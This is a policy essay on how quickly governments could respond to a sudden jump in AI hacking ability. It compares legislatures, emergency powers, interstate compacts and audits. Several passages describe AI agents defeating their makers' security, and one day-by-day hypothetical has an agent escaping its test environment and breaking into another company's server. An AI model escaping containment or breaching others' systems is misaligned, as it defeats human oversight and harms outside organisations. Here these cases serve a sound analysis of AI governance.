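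Opinion had shifted towards the states by November. The coalition that wrote to the Senate had asked for a strong federal minimum with states free to go further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer adopted that position in their outline of the SAFE AI Act (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, a Republican from Utah, welcomed the freedom it left her state. The three had not yet published the bill.

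All of these proposals will have to start again in January, because any bill that Congress has not passed, including H.R. 9925, lapses when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. The November elections made a strong law more likely, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). Hashim wrote on the morning after the vote that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and up to 261 House seats. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. He expects a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption, to pass in the first few months of 2027.

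President Trump can still veto a bill, as *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out. If every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so by Hashim's numbers Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts a possible federal standard but no end to the patchwork of state laws.

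If Hashim is right and the president signs a bill on 31 March 2027, that would be 358 days after Mythos Preview was announced. The July bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and for the licensing of verifiers. With the same deadline, those rules would arrive in late September 2027, on day 538. The hacking ability that prompted the debate will probably be widely available by April. Any duty or power that needs no further rule could start on signature, but Congress would still be no faster than the EU was with its Digital Omnibus. A bill can be blocked in either chamber, by the Senate's 60-vote threshold or by a presidential veto, and none of these obstacles comes from federalism.

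### China

China is a unitary state in which one party controls every level of government. The Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. The final version came out in July and took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion.

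The regulator could do this because it was writing an administrative rule under existing data and cybersecurity laws, and its rules on synthetic media, in force since January, covered similar ground. After hearing objections, it dropped the draft's requirement that AI output be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee, and instead asked for effective measures to improve accuracy.

Other Chinese rules have taken longer. The requirement to label AI-generated content took almost a year to go from draft to application, from September 2024 to September 2025. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a general AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023, but no such law had passed by the end of 2025. Legislators instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and the article took effect in January 2026.

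China's 2023 rules also have a gap like Europe's, because they exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. They did not stop DeepSeek from publishing the weights of R1 seventeen months later. The Chinese government was quick to control what chatbots tell its citizens, which it cared about a great deal, but that is weak evidence of how soon it would restrict a model for being good at hacking.

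A centralised state can also be slow to notice a problem. On 30 December 2019 the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues about a new illness, and on 3 January the police reprimanded him for it. Wuhan went into lockdown three days after national officials confirmed, on 20 January, that the virus was spreading between people, but in the three weeks before that confirmation, people who knew something had reason to keep quiet. An engineer at a Chinese AI company who found a dangerous capability might also have reason to keep quiet, and would have no second government to report it to.

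### Britain

A British government with a majority can pass laws faster than almost any other democratic government. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. It won a majority of more than 150 seats that July and repeated the promise in the King's Speech two weeks later. By the end of 2025, more than seventeen months later, it had not introduced a bill to create those rules.

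No canton, state or second party was blocking a bill. Ministers could have introduced one at any time, but evidently had other priorities, including good relations with Washington and with AI companies. Tsebelis's theory would predict this, since removing veto players allows a government to act but doesn't give it a reason to.

This is not an isolated case. In April 2019, the government published its plans for what became the Online Safety Act. Parliament passed the Act in October 2023, and companies had to comply with its first main duties in March 2025, almost six years after the plans. In January 2026, when people were using Grok to undress others in photographs, Parliament had already made creating such images an offence the previous June, but ministers had not yet brought the offence into force.

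Britain set up AISI in 2023 and so noticed the April 2026 jump in AI capability before almost everyone else, but it had no law that allowed it to respond.

### The argument for national authority

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *1,000 AI Bills* (2025) that Congress should set AI policy instead of the states. AI services cross state lines, so dozens of inconsistent laws raise costs for every developer, and small developers can least afford the lawyers. Legislators in a few large states could also set policy for people in other states, who never voted for them.

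The argument for one central government is mainly an argument against having too many rules, and it doesn't imply an earlier response. The ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected would have removed state rules without putting federal ones in their place. Trahan points out that it would have overridden the frontier AI laws in all three states.

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argued instead that the risks cross state lines and that only a framework written by both parties will outlast the next change of government. The revocation of Biden's order supports the second point.

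Bullock also argues that if AI comes to threaten national security, which he thinks possible within two years, only the federal government will have the staff and the constitutional role to deal with it. He thinks an agency should start early, even with modest duties, because it cannot build that ability in a few months. Illinois's audits illustrate his worry. Companies choose and pay their auditors, and the law gives the state no power to write detailed rules for them, so auditors may compete to be the most lenient. Under the June draft, federal officials could have licensed auditors, revoked licences and set rules on conflicts of interest. Bullock also notes that xAI satisfies California's law with a very thin safety framework, because the law only requires the framework to mention certain topics.

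I find no good answer to this in the states' record on auditing, but his argument has a weak point that he raises himself.

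## Powers written before the jump

Bullock's case for building a federal AI agency early also supports deciding in advance how to respond, since that decision takes up most of a legislature's response time. If a law already settles who may act, on what evidence and within what limits, officials only have to show that its conditions are met. The EU's protection of Ukrainian refugees in 2022 and the Swiss Federal Council's takeover from the cantons in 2020 both worked this way.

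Chemists can put a new synthetic drug on the market much faster than Congress can ban it, so in 1984 Congress gave the attorney general the power to ban a substance temporarily to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which exercises this power, must give public notice at least 30 days before imposing a ban. A temporary ban now lasts two years and can be extended once by a year. In February 2018 the agency banned a whole family of chemicals related to fentanyl, because makers had been altering the molecule to escape each new ban. Congress extended that ban several times and made it permanent in July 2025.

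Few such powers exist for frontier AI. The table lists those already in law and the two main ones in California's December bills.

| Device | Who acts | On what evidence | Soonest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: new computing threshold | European Commission, unless Parliament or the ministers object | Technical progress | Three months after adoption |
| AI Act: designating a single model | European Commission | The model's abilities, size or reach | Date of the decision |
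| AI Act: restricting or withdrawing a model | European Commission | A finding that this is "necessary and appropriate" | When the provider complies |
| SB 53: yearly review of definitions | California's Department of Technology, which can only advise | Recent developments | After a new law |
| RAISE Act: regulations, from January 2027 | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The office's own findings | At once, for an emergency rule |
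| AB 1 (bill): emergency order | Cal OES | A critical safety incident | At once |
| SB 27 (bill): limits on computing power | Cal OES | Findings and a review of milder options | Next quarterly review |

### What the European Commission can do

The Commission can change the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold, now 10²⁵ operations, through a delegated act, which it adopts alone under a power that Parliament and the ministers have given it. It has to consult experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks. Parliament and the ministers then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. A new threshold could therefore take effect about four months after the draft appears, half the time the Digital Omnibus needed. The power runs for five years at a time, and either Parliament or the ministers can revoke it at any point.

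Four months is too slow when a single model is dangerous, so the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It considers factors such as test results and how many businesses use the model, and it presumes a wide reach once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Designation requires the provider to assess and reduce risks, but it does not take the model off the market.

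Under a separate article, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where it finds this necessary and appropriate. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can accept binding promises instead of making the request. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

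Nobody knows how quickly this power would work, because the Act sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. The only indication so far is the Commission's slow review of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. The power also works only through the European market, so, like a sales ban, it does not reach unreleased models or published weights.

### What the American laws let officials change

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether legislators should update three definitions in SB 53: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It cannot change them itself. A July 2025 version of the bill would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, and the vetoed SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its thresholds every year. Under the final text of SB 53, a change recommended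 in January 2027 would ordinarily become law in January 2028. The review also leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the definition that failed in July.

The experts who advised Newsom had wanted more flexibility. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds imperfect but often necessary. They recommended a mechanism for updating the numbers over time and, if needed, changing what the law measures.

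New York came closer to this. Governor Hochul's amendments to the RAISE Act created an office that can write regulations, inside the department that supervises banks and insurers. New York agencies normally take comments on a proposed rule for 60 days, but if public safety requires it, they can immediately adopt an emergency rule that lasts up to 90 days. The office could change what developers have to report while the legislature is away, which no California official can do under SB 53. A rule that banned a release would probably fail in court, because the same amendments deliberately removed the Act's own ban.

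### California's recommendations

California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026) asked for new recommendations, citing as background incidents in which AI agents had defeated their makers' security and people had apparently tried to create bioweapons with AI products. Two months later, the agencies proposed powers that would cover far more than incident reports.

According to the Governor of California, companies would have to meet the state's baseline standards and let independent testers check their models during training, development and deployment. They would also have to prepare verified protocols for containing a model and shutting it down, which the state could order in an emergency. The agencies wanted the authority to cap recursive self-improvement (AI designing its own successor) but advised against using it yet, so the state would hold the power in advance and might never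 use it.

Neither of the two audit laws that Newsom signed in September makes testing compulsory. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that developers do not have to use SB 813's state-approved verifiers. If somebody later sues a company over harm, a court can treat a verifier's review as relevant to liability but not as conclusive. AB 1405's register of auditors starts only in 2029. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzes an earlier version of the bill, describes minimum standards for audits under state statutes, but no California statute yet requires a frontier developer to have an audit. SB 813's criteria for approving verifiers are due on 1 May 2027, so if a jump came before then, the state would probably have no approved verifiers.

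### AB 1 and SB 27

AB 1 would require state-assigned evaluators inside every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally or releasing it. They would have one hour, instead of 24, to report an incident that put lives at imminent risk. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain such an incident or disclose information about it. AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that officials could stop a model's training in an emergency.

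The bill would also cut SB 53's computing threshold tenfold, as Mowshowitz points out, to the EU's figure of 10²⁵ operations. This would mostly offset the progress made since SB 53 was introduced. By Epoch AI's estimate of how fast computing needs fall, a tenfold cut offsets about 27 months of progress, roughly the time between January 2025, when SB 53 began its passage, and the earliest AB 1 could take effect, around April 2027. The new threshold would then become outdated as the old one did, unless legislators let an official change it.

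SB 27 does not depend on an emergency. Large developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify them. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, Cal OES could then limit the computing power that goes into building more capable systems, delay or limit a company's internal use of models that automate AI research, and require a minimum share of computing power for reducing risk. It would first have to make findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Cal OES would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter, and that Becker wants to cover the five fastest-moving labs, which he did not name.

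These limits would mainly lengthen the time available, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would, while AB 1 would shorten the response time. They would also leave some room for growth. If Cal OES capped self-improvement at 20% of a company's computing power, a company that doubled its data centres could double that work and still comply. At METR's latest doubling time, models' time horizons grow by nearly 80% between quarterly reviews. Mowshowitz reads the bill as potentially allowing absolute limits on how far capabilities may advance. Such limits would remove that room for growth, but companies would fight them harder than any other provision.

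California legislators opened their session by introducing more than a dozen AI bills, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). One would impose criminal penalties on developers whose systems escape human control. Such penalties may make companies more careful, but they give officials no way to stop a model when it escapes.

### Powers that several governments share

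States can prepare together through an interstate compact, a contract that each legislature adopts as law. Congress has to approve a compact only if it would increase the states' power at the federal government's expense. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, southern governors agreed on rules for lending one another staff and equipment. The agreement grew into the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996 and all fifty states have joined. A governor who declares an emergency can ask other states for help within hours, because the compact already specifies who pays and who is liable. States could lend one another cyber specialists or AI model evaluators on the same terms.

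A compact can also create a body that writes rules. Under the insurance compact, a joint commission sets standards for life insurance and similar products, and an insurer files a product once for all the member states. The first states joined in 2004, and the compact took about two more years to gather enough members to start work. California, New York and Illinois could set up such a commission for frontier AI, and it could correct the definition of a reportable incident for all three states at once. But a compact commission may have less power than its members intend. In 2020 Colorado's Supreme Court held that the legislature could not let the insurance commission override a Colorado statute.

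Swiss cantons make similar agreements, called concordats. The federal parliament can bind cantons that refuse to join, but only in fields that the constitution lists, which include universities, waste and specialised medicine but not AI.

Mutual recognition means that one government accepts another's checks instead of repeating them. Switzerland could accept an Illinois audit, or a test by AISI, as evidence that a model meets a Swiss standard. SB 53 allows this for incident reports. Cal OES may designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as California's, and a company that follows it then meets California's reporting requirement too.

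Switzerland and the EU have recognised each other's product certificates since 2002, but the EU declined to update the chapter on medical devices, which lapsed on 26 May 2021, the day the Federal Council broke off talks on a broader treaty. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint representatives in the EU and relabel their products, while Switzerland went on accepting European certificates. A small country could do the same with AI audits, writing into law before a jump in AI capability whose audits it accepts, without needing anyone else's agreement. But if ten governments rely on one auditor, they all share its mistakes.

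A fourth way to join jurisdictions is a federal minimum that states may exceed. It would cover the 47 states without a frontier law from its first day, and California could still act on a danger the federal trigger missed. The Senate draft that Stan described would give the federal government power to block releases and would also override state laws. If its trigger missed a new danger, only Congress could fix the trigger.

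### One jump, day by day

Suppose AB 1 and SB 27 are already in force, and a developer in San Francisco finds that its unreleased model can break into well-defended company networks. Three days later, an agent running on the model leaves its test environment and enters another company's server. The table compares a response using the prepared powers with one that relies on ordinary legislation. The reporting deadline comes from AB 1, and the other early dates are assumptions. The timeline for ordinary legislation follows the pace of California's response to the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI informed the public eight days after the attack ended.

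| Day | With the prepared powers | With ordinary legislation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The compulsory assessment reveals the jump, and the state's evaluator sees the result | Only the developer knows |
| 3 | The agent enters an outside server | The same |
| 4 | Cal OES has the developer's report | The developer may have no duty to report |
| 5 | Cal OES orders the company to stop running the model and disclose what happened | |
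| 7 | The company asks a judge to suspend the order | |
| 11 | | The developer tells the public |
| 21 | The judge upholds, narrows or suspends the order | |
| By 91 | Cal OES reviews the limits on computing power | Officials study the problem |
| 150 | | Legislators introduce bills |
| 264 | | Earliest date for a new law, with a two-thirds majority |
| 540 | | The same law with a simple majority |

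The response takes five days on one route and at least 264 on the other. If such an ability becomes widely available after 6 to 12 months, the faster legislative route still finishes within that period, but the slower one finishes about half a year after it. The two-thirds majority needed for immediate effect is achievable. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the state Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to none, and 27 would have been enough.

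A rival would probably match the model within weeks, as GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview. Cal OES could then use the same power again within days. A legislature that had written its law to address the first company's mistake might have to start over.

The disclosure part of the order could matter more abroad than the stop itself. Swiss officials have no authority over the developer, but a hospital in Zurich can repair its network once it learns which weaknesses the model exploited. The AI Office in Brussels might already know about the model, because companies must notify it of the largest ones, but the office could restrict the model only if the developer offered it in the EU.

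The prepared powers work much less well if the agent never escapes. The state's evaluator would still see the test result on day 0. But Bauer-Kahan describes the emergency orders as a way to contain an incident, and a test result may not count as one. SB 27's power to delay internal use concerns models that automate AI research, so it might not cover a model whose dangerous capability is hacking. White describes a broader power for Cal OES to limit the deployment of frontier models, which might apply. Unless the final texts settle this, California could have both laws in force and still be unable to act until a break-in happens.

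Even with an incident, the five-day response works only if the evaluator understands the result, the company reports honestly, someone at Cal OES is ready to act, the order is lawful and the company obeys it. If each of these has an independent 90% chance of going right, there is a 59% chance that all five do.

### Wrong triggers

Legislators who write a trigger in advance have to guess what the danger will look like. In 2015 EU governments had a directive for a "mass influx" of refugees but never agreed that one had occurred. SB 53 covers injuries and deceptive models, but AI agents later broke into a company without hurting anybody. A broader trigger, such as the AI Act's "necessary and appropriate", covers more cases but relies more on the judgment of officials, who may hesitate for the reasons that delayed the Swiss restrictions in autumn 2020.

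One remedy is to let test results count as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues argued that AI policy should rely on simulations and adversarial testing as well as on observed harm. A law could let officials act when a model completes a named test, such as AISI's hardest cyber range, in most of its attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra would have set off this trigger in November 2026, before any break-in by that model. The test would need constant updating, because every frontier model may soon pass it, and it would then no longer help officials tell models apart.

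Already having a legal power may also make a government complacent. In March 2020, the European countries that scored best on readiness for health emergencies tended to act later than the others. Regular drills might help prevent this, but nobody has run one for an AI shutdown order.

### Abuse of standing powers

An official who can halt a training run can also threaten to do so to punish a critic or help a competitor. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic shows that leaving such powers out of the law does not prevent this. A law written in advance for such cases could have required reasons, a hearing within days and an end date for the order.

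An end date works only if someone other than the holder of the power has to renew it. Presidents have extended the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, because the law lets them do it themselves. By contrast, Congress had to vote repeatedly to extend the fentanyl ban. The six-month limit on Swiss emergency ordinances also involves parliament, which makes it a better model for AI orders than a date that Cal OES could extend alone.

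Courts are the other check, and they are more likely to uphold powers prepared in advance than improvised ones. In 1991 the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the temporary drug bans because Congress had set clear conditions for them. The Swiss clause behind the Credit Suisse bond write-off was struck down partly because no formal law supported it. Companies and the Justice Department can also challenge a state law soon after it passes, and Moses expects federal resistance to any binding safety requirement in California. A defeat in 2027 would be a setback, but legislators would have time to repair the law, whereas a defeat on day 21 of an emergency would leave the state without the power while it was needed.

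Judges and officials also need some idea of how strong the evidence for a halt must be. Suppose a two-week halt costs a developer $100 million, and an attack would do $1 billion of damage, the figure in SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. The halt is worth its cost if it has more than a 10% chance of preventing the attack. For $10 billion of damage, the threshold falls to 1%. Officials could seldom estimate such chances well, but the arithmetic suggests that a short halt on moderate evidence can be reasonable even when a permanent ban would not be.

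### Regulators without expertise

Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) says California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and the report's list of contributors shows how hard that may be. One of them has since gone to work for Cal OES, but Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the experts behind SB 53's design, is now at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI.

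Independent evaluators are the usual answer, but *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of relying on them. An evaluator needs the company's cooperation to see anything useful and may hope for a job there. AB 1 addresses part of this problem by having the state assign evaluators, which Illinois's law does not do. Becker said the cost of independent evaluation under SB 27 was still being worked out. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI suggests that a small team can learn a lot, though OpenAI allowed the investigation and the team accepted limits on its scope.

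Expertise matters most when officials have to decide whether to lift an order. To stop a model, Cal OES needs evidence of one danger, which an incident report may provide. Before it lets the company start again, it needs some assurance that the danger has gone, and it will have to judge this while the company loses money every day and rivals catch up. If an order lapsed after 30 days unless the state published reasons for renewing it, officials would at least have to decide by a known date whether to keep it in place.
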